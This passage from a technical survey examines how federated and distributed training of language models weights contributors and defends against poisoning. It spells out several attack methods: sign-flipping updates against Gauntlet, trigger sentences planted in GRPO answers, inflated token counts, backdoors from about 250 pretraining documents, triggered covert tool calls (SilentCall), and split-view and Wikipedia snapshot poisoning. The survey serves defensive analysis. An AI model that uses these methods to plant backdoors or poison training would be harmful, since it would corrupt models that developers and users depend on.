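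If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely when the clients are organisations, since the participants have contracts with each other and professional staff maintain their software. They found that data poisoning had no effect in this setting, even on plain averaging. A faulty update could still come from any of the ten hospitals, so the operator should at least test the defence against one client that sends arbitrary values.

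For a public app, the tester could raise the attacker's share of updates, rather than its share of clients, until the defence fails. The tester could then compare that share with the largest share the server's limits allow to see how much margin is left.

### Warning signs in operation

A slow attack is hard to notice after deployment because nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without it. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service that could have reached 85% accuracy but settles at 78% to 82%, which its operator assumes is the best achievable. It helps to keep a record of every accepted and rejected update and to have a reference for comparison, such as a model trained only by clients the operator has good reason to trust.

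To reduce the risk of damage from poisoning, *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, recommends a low server learning rate and a large pool of clients from which the server selects only a few at a time. A low rate slows training because it shortens every step, including honest ones. A large pool helps an asynchronous server only if the server decides who trains next, since otherwise the fastest clients train most often.

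None of the signs below proves that an attack is under way, because honest clients can cause every one of them.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Error jumps after a single merge | A boosted update, or a faulty client | Restore the previous version and cap the length of updates |
| Accuracy drifts down while few updates fail the filter | An attack within the normal range, or a change in users' data | Compare with the reference model, cap each client's share and lower the maximum staleness |
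| A few clients supply most accepted updates | Flooding, or very fast honest devices | Cap updates per client, or choose at random who trains next |
| The server rejects mainly slow clients | A filter that mistakes age for malice | Compare updates only with others from the same version |
| The server rejects mainly clients with rare data | Trusted data that lack their examples, or a strict similarity test | Add such examples to the trusted set and retest the threshold |
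| The server accepts almost everything late in training | A fixed tolerance that loosens as gradients shrink | Scale the tolerance with the length of the trusted gradient |
| Error rises in one class while overall accuracy holds | Label flipping, or the loss of clients that hold that class | Check acceptance by class and inspect recent contributors |
| Many new accounts send nearly identical updates | One attacker with many accounts, or a software fault | Verify devices and cap the combined weight of new clients |
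| Clients report versions that differ from the server's record | False claims about staleness, or a software fault | Use only the server's record and accept one result per task |

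## Weighting contributors when a language model is trained by many parties

Large language models are usually trained in data centres where one operator controls every machine, but some groups now train them over the internet on machines that belong to many parties. Each party still sends an update, so a server can give it less weight if it is old, score it or cap its norm. Unlike in most federated learning, the training text is usually public, so the server can also choose what each client trains on and test the result on similar text.

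### Pseudo-gradients

A full update for a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far too much to send over a home or office connection after every training step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging so that clients communicate rarely. Each client copies the global model, trains for many steps on its own share of the text, and subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with:

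$$\delta_i=w_{\text{start}}-w_{i,\text{end}}$$

This difference is called a pseudo-gradient because the server treats it as a single gradient, although it combines many steps. If a parameter starts at 2.0 and ends at 2.5, the pseudo-gradient is −0.5, and subtracting it raises the global value. A FedBuff client sends the same difference with the opposite sign.

The server averages the pseudo-gradients and applies the average with Nesterov momentum, which keeps the model moving partly in the direction of earlier updates. On C4, a large collection of web text, training across eight clients did as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

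As with any plain average, one client can set the result by scaling up its pseudo-gradient, and momentum prolongs the damage. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, about 35% of a bad update's contribution to the momentum remains after ten more merges.

### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, which lets anyone join a training run without approval and pays them for useful work. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that records scores and distributes payments. A validator does the judging that a server does in federated learning. In each round:

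1. Clients upload their pseudo-gradients to cloud storage during a short window. The validator ignores any that arrive early or late.
2. The validator runs cheap checks on many clients, covering punctuality, file format and whether the client's model matches its own.
3. It picks a few clients at random, five per round in the live run, and measures how much each one's contribution lowers the loss on a random batch of training text.
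4. It repeats the measurement on the text it assigned to that client.
5. It updates the clients' ratings and merges the contributions of the 15 with the highest scores.

The measurement in step 3, called the loss score, is Zeno's score without the penalty for long updates. The validator's trial step is smaller than the learning rate because one client's contribution is noisier than the average of many, so a full step can raise the loss even when the client is honest.

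A client's loss scores can vary widely between consecutive rounds, but the order of clients within a round is more stable. Gauntlet therefore ranks the five clients it has just scored and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A client's rating rises when it outranks others, and the rating carries over to rounds in which the validator doesn't test that client.

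Step 4 deals with clients that avoid the work. All uploads are public, so a client could copy someone else's, or register several times and send the same file from each account. The validator therefore assigns different text to each client and checks whether the contribution helps more on that text than on random text. The result $s$ is +1 if it does and −1 if it does not, and the validator keeps a moving average:

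$$\mu\leftarrow\gamma\mu+(1-\gamma)\,s$$

If an honest client passes 80% of these comparisons, its average $\mu$ settles near 0.6. A copier passes about half, so its average settles near zero. The client's final score is $\mu$ times its rating, so a copier's score is near zero even if the contribution it copied was excellent. Each failed quick check also multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its value.

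Passing this test suggests that a client used its assigned text, but a client that mixed some poisoned examples into that text could also pass.

Gauntlet checks how stale the client's model is. Every merge moves each parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, so dividing the average difference between two models by the learning rate roughly gives the number of steps between them. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and an average difference of 0.0012, the client is about three steps away, which is Gauntlet's limit. But the client itself supplies the sample of parameters used in the check, so it could train on an older model and send current values.

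### How much one contributor can do

The validator rescales the 15 clients' updates to the same length and averages them with equal weight. It then keeps only the sign of each value in the average, so no client can enlarge the step by sending a longer update.

An attacker can still concentrate its update's length on a few values. Suppose an update has a million values, and each of 14 honest clients sends one with a Euclidean length of 1 spread evenly, so that each value has a magnitude of 0.001. Where all 14 agree on a value's sign, their contributions add up to a magnitude of 0.014. An attacker that puts its whole length into 5,000 values can give each a magnitude of about 0.0141, which is enough to reverse the direction of all of them. It could reverse many more where honest clients disagree. Gauntlet averages contributions in a compressed form that spreads each value over neighbouring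 parameters, so the actual number of reversed values would differ.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two risks: the scores can miss malicious behaviour, and a client can submit one bad contribution before its rating falls. Random testing makes the second risk more serious. If 25 clients take part and the validator scores five at random each round, a client has a 33% chance of going five rounds without a loss test. The validator runs the quick checks on the top 15 clients more often, but those checks don't measure how a contribution affects the model.

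A backdoor is an example of the first risk, because random web text, like any trusted set, is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger.

Gauntlet discourages people from opening many accounts by squaring scores before it calculates payments. Someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) should therefore earn more by running one strong client than ten weak ones. This deters people who want money, but someone who wants influence can still control a third of the merge with five accounts in the top 15, whatever those accounts earn. Each account must still train on its own text, so gaining this influence takes computing power.

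The validator is also a single point of trust. Several validators can help set payments, but the one with the most tokens staked chooses the top 15.

### From 1.2 billion parameters to 72 billion

The first live run trained Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, for 20,000 rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then used Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large. The table compares both models with conventionally trained ones on tests of everyday situations (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy). Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model trains on.

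| Model | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag, % | PIQA, % | ARC-Easy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | Open to anyone | 100 to 200 billion | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| 1B comparison model | Central | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| Covenant-72B | Open to anyone | 1.1 trillion | 80.6 | 81.6 | 80.9 |
| LLM360 K2, 65B | Central | 1.4 trillion | 82.9 | 82.5 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 2 trillion | 84.3 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

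Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two centrally trained models of similar size, although one of them, LLaMA-2, dates from 2023 and newer models are much stronger. The comparison is also inexact because the models were trained on different text.

At least 70 participants contributed, each expected to have eight or more NVIDIA B200 processors, so an attacker would need expensive hardware to take part. Clients trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent about 70 seconds communicating. Such short exchanges depend on heavy compression. A client sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed at full precision. The client carries over most of what it left out to the next round.

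Covenant-72B limits long contributions by scaling them relative to the median length, and merges at most 20 per round. On average, 24.4 clients submitted a contribution and the validator accepted 16.9, leaving out 31%. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from this figure, because the limit of 20 can exclude good work and nobody knows which of the other clients were honest.

Neither paper reports a controlled poisoning test. For Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues simulated three clients: a normal one, one that processed twice as much text, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings clearly separated the three. Lidin and colleagues also say that equalising the lengths of updates greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine clients in practice, but without known attackers it is hard to tell how much protection this gave. The benchmark scores show that paid strangers can train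 a competent model together, but they don't rule out a backdoor.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs. Each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. A rule that weights parameter updates would not protect those intermediate results, which a malicious machine could also corrupt.

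### Late pseudo-gradients

Gauntlet avoids staleness by keeping all participants on the same model version. In an earlier design, clients' models could drift apart, which made it hard to tell whether a poor score came from the contribution or from a difference between the client's model and the validator's. Most work on accepting late pseudo-gradients assumes that one operator controls all the machines.

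Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, tested what happens when the server applies DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients one at a time. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for a 20-million-parameter model trained by four clients.

| Method | Clients equally fast | Very different speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous DiLoCo | 41.35 | 41.35 |
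| Asynchronous DiLoCo | 44.27 | 44.27 |
| Delayed momentum and adjusted workloads | 41.27 | 41.13 |

Asynchronous training did just as badly when all clients were equally fast, so slow clients can't explain most of the loss. How momentum builds up within a group of updates seems to matter more. Suppose four clients return the same pseudo-gradient $g$, momentum is 0.9 and starts at zero, and the learning rate is 1. If the server averages the four and takes one step, the model moves by $1.9g$. If it applies them one after another, the model moves by $12.1g$. Dividing each update by four still gives $3.0g$, because each step adds momentum from the steps before it.

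This may be why FedAsync's polynomial discount hardly helped. Discarding updates more than ten versions old also helped little. A buffer closed much of the gap but made early training unstable. Liu and colleagues did better by updating the momentum only once every few merges and giving slower clients fewer local steps, so that all clients finished at about the same time. A client half as fast as the quickest would do 25 steps instead of 50.

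They also assigned text from whichever part of the collection had been used least in training. This lets a faster machine take over part of a slower one's share, so training on rare data need not depend on slow clients.

Later results also point to momentum. Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with updates eight rounds late. With DiLoCo's usual momentum, the loss reached 241, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. Removing the momentum and retuning the learning rate brought it down to 7.56. Their own method multiplies each update by

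$$e^{-0.2\tau}\cdot\frac{1+\cos(\pi\tau/32)}{2}$$

and drops anything more than 32 rounds old. At a staleness of 8 the weight is 0.17, and at 16 it is 0.02. After tuning, the loss was 7.20.

That is weak evidence for the discount itself. The server applies the updates with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the updates. If every update is equally late, as they seem to have been in the main tests, the discount shrinks the step and the recent size by the same factor and almost cancels out. The runs were also very short, at 150 rounds of eight steps.

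In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) correct late updates according to their direction. The server compares each block of parameters in an update with the current momentum. It keeps blocks that agree, turns weakly agreeing ones towards the momentum and removes part of whatever points the other way. In a test that trained a tiny model on non-IID text in several languages, with clients of different speeds, the final loss was 7.91, only slightly lower than the 7.96 of the best alternative. Ordinary momentum reached 8.29.

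In the uneven-speed setting, the fastest of the five clients sent 58.2% of the updates, so it largely determined the momentum that served as the standard for the other four. If that client were malicious, the server would shift honest updates towards the attack.

Another approach, like SecureAFL, estimates what a late gradient would be at the current model, but uses a cruder approximation. Liu and colleagues found little benefit from this. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) reports that it was also ineffective when a model's layers were split across machines, while a correction in the optimiser helped.

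The largest of these experiments come from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides a cluster into independent groups of machines, called learners, so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others. The server can merge as soon as one learner reports, but it waits briefly for more if time allows. In a test with eight learners on two kinds of chip, this short wait raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 51.4% to 55.3%, compared with 54.4% when the server waited for all eight.

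The server weights each learner by

$$\text{tokens}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

where both counts start from the learner's last update from the server. A learner that goes twice as long between updates at the same speed gets twice the weight, the opposite of an age discount. The rule rewards completed work and trusts each learner's own report of it. If one of eight equal learners doubled its reported token count but not its steps, its weight would quadruple and its share would rise from 12.5% to 36%. That is a reasonable risk when one company owns all the machines, but an open network would have to verify the counts.

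In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, a five-billion-parameter model scored 69.8% on the text benchmarks, the same as without failures. The machines did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed machines. These tests cover learners that disappear and return with old parameters, but not learners that send harmful updates.

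### Old answers in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Long answers take time to write, so some systems continue training while answers are still being written. The answers then come from an older version of the model, so the server receives stale text instead of stale gradients. According to *Relax* (2026), AReaL, a 2025 system, separates writing from training in this way and speeds up training by up to 2.77 times. AReaL uses a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adapted for stale answers.

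*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides an answer's age into the time spent writing it and the time it waits to be used. If the model starts an answer at version 10 and finishes it at version 13, and the trainer uses it at version 17, three versions of staleness come from writing and four from waiting. The paper's method, PACE, sets the number of answers to reject based on how full the waiting pool is, and selects which ones based on their effective staleness. On mathematics problems, it gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time savings of training asynchronously.

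A trainer can reweight an answer written by an earlier version of the model by its importance ratio, which is the probability that the current model would write it divided by the probability that the earlier version would. Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000, and that answer could dominate the training step. Capping the weight prevents this but introduces bias, because capped answers count for less than they should. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a convergence bound that shows this tradeoff and proposes weights that keep the bias small when answers arrive late.

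Weighting answers by age or by probability ratio corrects for a mismatch between model versions but does not detect malicious contributions. A malicious contributor can fetch the newest model, write a harmful answer instead of sampling one from it, and report the probability the model assigns to that answer. The answer then has an age of zero and a ratio of 1, so it gets full weight.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested poisoning attacks on GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. The participants exchange answers as text. Suppose two of four answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, so that each correct answer is 0.5 above average. If one of the correct answers also contains a sentence the attacker wants the model to repeat, and the scoring program checks only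 the final result, training makes that sentence more likely too. On mathematics and coding tasks, the attacks reached success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 training iterations.

Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences. One checks the probability the model assigns to each answer, and the other uses a language model to judge the text. The defences stopped every attack except one that submitted correct but needlessly long answers to waste computing time. In an asynchronous system, the probability check would need to tolerate answers from older models, because the current model may assign a low probability to an honest one, and an attacker could exploit that tolerance.

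### Poisoned fine-tuning

In federated fine-tuning, each client adapts an existing language model to its own examples, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to one of the model's large weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which clients send only these small matrices and the server averages them.

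When the earlier defences cap or compare LoRA updates, they should measure the product $BA$ instead of the two matrices separately, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. If a client multiplies $B$ by ten and divides $A$ by ten, the product stays the same, but the matrices now look far from everyone else's. Measuring them separately can also misjudge an update's size, since doubling both matrices makes the product four times as large.

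*ProtegoFed* deals with poisoned examples spread across many clients, which could happen if they all collected data from the same contaminated source. If 5% of each client's examples are poisoned, there is no majority of clean clients to compare against, and removing any client discards 19 good examples for every poisoned one. *ProtegoFed* therefore looks for poisoned examples rather than malicious clients, and combines information from several clients because one client's data may not be enough to identify the poisoned examples.

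*FedGraph* (2026) focuses on clients and uses graph-based clustering to defend against backdoors from poisoned training data. It reports that existing defences have clear limitations in language-model fine-tuning, and that its method reduces backdoors without harming performance on the main task. An operator has to set a similarity threshold and a clustering parameter, and both could affect how many unusual but honest clients the server excludes. The attacks studied in this field may also be unrealistic, since the survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most backdoor studies make strong assumptions about the attacker and test a narrow range of conditions.

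Fine-tuning on people's preferences makes non-IID data even harder to handle. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) gives the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both may produce the same gradients, so Krum or a median can't separate them. The paper suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, or checking that the model still behaves as expected on prompts with known safe answers. It acknowledges that neither method can tell the community from the attacker, though both make attacks harder.

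## Whether similar weights can screen poisoned training documents

Most large language models learn from text that a single developer has collected, much of it from the web, so anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to the training data. The developer could weight this data much as a federated server weights updates, treating each document or website as a client and the gradient it produces during training as an update. The performance of a document or website is how much training on it lowers the loss on held-out text that the developer trusts.

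The analogy is weakest in identifying contributors. A federated server can give each client a credential and keep a record of its behaviour. On the web, one site may carry text by thousands of people, one person can publish on many sites, and a domain can change hands. The developer also has no earlier contributions to compare a new document with.

The number of documents is a further problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, starts from 252.6 billion web documents and keeps 9.7 billion after filtering and deduplication. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from 245 billion pages. Gauntlet, by comparison, tests five clients per round. Scoring documents by their gradients would take a lot of computation and memory even for a small part of such a collection. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one gradient takes 26 gigabytes at two bytes per value,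 and ordinary training doesn't produce a separate gradient for each document, because it computes one for the whole batch. The scores would also go out of date as training changed the model.

### Reweighting examples with a clean set

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, developed a method for images with wrong labels. For each training example in a batch, it estimates how much the loss on a small clean set would fall if that example counted slightly more in the next step. With plain gradient descent, the answer is proportional to the inner product of the example's gradient $g_i$ and the average gradient $v$ on the clean set. The weights are

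$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\langle v,g_i\rangle)}{\sum_j \max(0,\langle v,g_j\rangle)}$$

and if no example has a positive inner product, every weight is zero. FLTrust uses almost the same rule, but with the cosine in place of the inner product. Here an example with a longer gradient gets more weight.

Suppose a model has three parameters and the clean set gives $v=(2,1,0)$.

| Example | Gradient | Inner product with v | Weight |
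|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.8 |
| B | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| C, wrong label | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The weighted gradient is (1.8, −0.2, 0), and C has no influence on the step.

Suppose the third parameter matters only when an input contains a backdoor's trigger. The clean set has no such inputs, so the third value of $v$ is zero. If an attacker replaces A with a document whose gradient is (2, 0, 10), its inner product is still 4 and its weight is still 0.8. The weighted gradient becomes (1.8, −0.2, 8), so most of the step now trains the backdoor. A backdoored update can likewise pass a test on trusted data because that data doesn't contain the trigger.

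The published results concern accidental errors. Ren and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images random wrong labels and used 1,000 clean images to set the weights. Accuracy was 68.0% without weights and 86.9% with them. Random weights, which use no clean images, reached 86.1%, so little of the gain can come from identifying wrong labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make it harder for the model to memorise errors.

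A harder test changed 40% of the labels to a single class, which is closer to what an attacker might do. Random weights reached only 69.5% accuracy, while reweighting with ten clean images per class reached 86.7%. Stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same clean images reached 85.2%. Reweighting took about three times as long as ordinary training, which would be hard to justify for a language model if a short period of clean fine-tuning does nearly as well.

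### Influence estimates and domain weights

An influence estimate asks how a finished model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies the idea to language models, to find and suppress training text that makes them toxic. The standard approximation is

$$I(x_i)\approx-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(x_i,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss on the example $x_i$, $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, and $f$ is whatever output the developer cares about. If $f$ is the loss on clean text, a negative value marks a helpful example. Leaving out $H^{-1}$ gives a cheaper estimate that compares gradients directly, as the reweighting rule does.

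The developer can also set $f$ to the probability of a known bad answer, to find which documents made that answer more likely. This could expose a backdoor that a test on clean text would miss. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) found the comparison unreliable for long answers, because a few harmful words contribute little to a gradient that mostly reflects harmless ones. It instead starts from a small set of training examples already known to be unsafe, which a developer who has never seen the backdoor would not have.

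*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested influence estimates on summarisation models whose training data contained poisoned examples, such as a positive document paired with a negative summary. It scored every example against 1,000 clean documents. The 20% with the highest scores contained 87% to 89% of the poison. The top 10% contained 71% to 73%, and taking the top half tripled the false positives.

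These are good results for choosing examples to inspect, which is how the paper uses them, but using the method as a filter would discard many clean examples. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 examples are poisoned. Discarding the top 20% would remove about 880 poisoned examples and 19,120 clean ones, and leave 120 poisoned examples in the data. The method also requires training on the poisoned data before computing any scores. That may be practical for fine-tuning, but for pretraining it would mean training the whole model once just to decide what to remove.

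DoReMi, a method from 2023, weights whole domains, such as books, encyclopedia articles and web pages, instead of scoring individual documents. It first trains a small reference model. It then trains a second small model while shifting weight towards the domains where that model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. The resulting weights determine the mix of text for a large model. Each step multiplies a domain's weight by $e^{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the excess loss and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Ignoring a small smoothing term, two equally weighted domains with excess losses of 0.1 and 0.3 would have weights of 0.45 and 0.55 after one step at $\eta=1$.

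DoReMi is meant to make training more efficient, and it weights whole domains rather than individual documents, so it can't stop a small attack. A few hundred poisoned documents in a domain of ten million would hardly change the domain's average loss. Even if the domain's weight fell by half, its clean documents would lose as much weight as the poisoned ones.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

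*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest published test of poisoned pretraining data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the standard amount of data. In each case they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

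Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write normally except after the trigger, when it would produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

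The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard amount of training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training across the sizes, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

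Smaller experiments gave the same pattern for other behaviours:

- Souly and colleagues resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more of them when they were concentrated in a few batches.
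- They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.
- They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

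This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model to drop the response. A median fails only when the attacker holds half of the weight, but here the attacker succeeded with less than two millionths of the tokens. Limiting attackers to a small share of the data is therefore no protection by itself. Collecting more text may even help attackers, because it gives them more places to publish while the number of documents they need stays about the same.

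### Limits of the result, and later work

Souly and colleagues inserted their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the experiments don't show how many would get past a developer's filters. The largest model was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that making a model write gibberish doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

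It is also uncertain whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence inconclusive. In an appendix, they report that training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. This training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, so the results probably overstate what general safety training would do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites Souly and colleagues as having shown that the backdoors survive.

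*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour, calling a software tool without the user's knowledge when a trigger appears. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the model needed far more of them. No backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore stay constant as the dataset grows but rise with the difficulty of the behaviour.

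Training on clean data also discouraged the models in these runs from calling the tool when the trigger was absent. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models called the tool on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. A larger clean dataset can therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without making it harder to plant.

Poison without a trigger seems to behave differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments in public discussions to make models favour one named option over another. The table shows how often its smallest model (65 million parameters) preferred the attacker's option.

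| Poisoned share of tokens | Before instruction tuning, % | After instruction tuning, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| 0.001% | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| 0.01% | 64.8 | 62.0 |
| 0.1% | 73.9 | 63.9 |

Here the effect grew steadily with the amount of poison. Ordinary text may discuss the same options and pull the model the other way, which doesn't happen with a secret trigger because ordinary text doesn't contain it. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% remained at 65 million parameters, but less than 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion. A performance score might also detect this kind of poison, since held-out text can include questions about the same options.

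### What down-weighting would have to achieve

Neither Souly and colleagues nor the later studies tested a weighting rule on poisoned pretraining data. The conditions below are therefore inferences from their results.

Weights based on a held-out score can screen out poisoned documents only if the backdoor affects that score. When Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the original on eight standard benchmarks, no score changed by more than one percentage point. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 open models fine-tuned on data that was 1% poison. In 11 of them, the most effective form of the attack worked more than 70% of the time, but benchmark scores fell by at most one point. If training on a poisoned document leaves the held-out loss unchanged, a developer who sets weights by that loss has no reason to lower the document's weight.

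A score might still catch the gibberish documents, because random tokens teach a model nothing useful, but it would be penalising the poor text rather than the trigger. An attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests can write fluent documents. Many of these would also help the model predict ordinary text, so the score might not catch them.

The weights would also have to be very low. Suppose a backdoor depends on the total weight of the poisoned documents, and the threshold lies between the 100 documents that failed and the 250 that worked. Giving each of 250 documents a weight of 0.4 reduces the total to 100, but the attacker can restore it to 250 by publishing 625 documents. At a weight of 0.01, the attacker would need 25,000 documents, which is a more serious obstacle if the developer can also detect mass publication.

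Even this may overstate the protection. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. If a lower weight works like a lower learning rate, an attacker whose documents had their weight cut to a sixteenth would also need only 4.5 times as many. The comparison is loose, because the lower rate applied to the clean examples as well.

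Finally, the rule would have to avoid penalizing honest documents. If a developer's filter wrongly rejected just 0.1% of 9.7 billion documents, it would discard 9.7 million honest ones. In a 250-document attack, that is at least 38,800 honest documents discarded for each poisoned one caught. Down-weighting loses less than rejection, but rare languages and specialist subjects could still lose much of their influence, as slow clients with rare data do in federated training.

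### When web pages change after collection

In asynchronous training, an update loses value gradually as the global model changes, but a web document can become dangerous all at once. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets that list the addresses and captions of images but leave the images on their original websites. If a website's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images at the same addresses to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

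Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In a simulated attack, they used 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the set, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They checked two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

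Giving older datasets less weight would be a poor defence. Older datasets contain more expired domains, but COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Halving the weight of old entries would also do little against an attacker who had 40,000 images to choose from and could use 2,000 instead of 1,000.

The right check is whether the downloaded file exactly matches the original. When the collector first sees a file, it computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and publishes it with the file's address. The downloader computes the hash again and discards the file if the two differ. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Like a federated server's own record of model versions, a hash lets the developer verify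 a claim about the past.

The check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a 3.3-million-image dataset with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A matching hash also doesn't show that a file is safe, because an attacker could have poisoned it before the collector first saw it.

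Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers usually train on its periodic snapshots, and editors reverse most vandalism within minutes or hours. But the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a harmful edit just before an article is copied, and the snapshot will keep it even if editors remove it soon after. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else stopped the edits. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

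Waiting before using new text helps catch poisoning, whereas a staleness discount would favour the newest text. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied corrections from trusted editors, it would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with about 50% after five minutes. Saving articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from an edit that lasts 2.5 hours. Both measures need people who notice bad edits, so attackers could target less active articles or languages with few editors, and the wider web has no such editors.

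### Filters, source limits and removal

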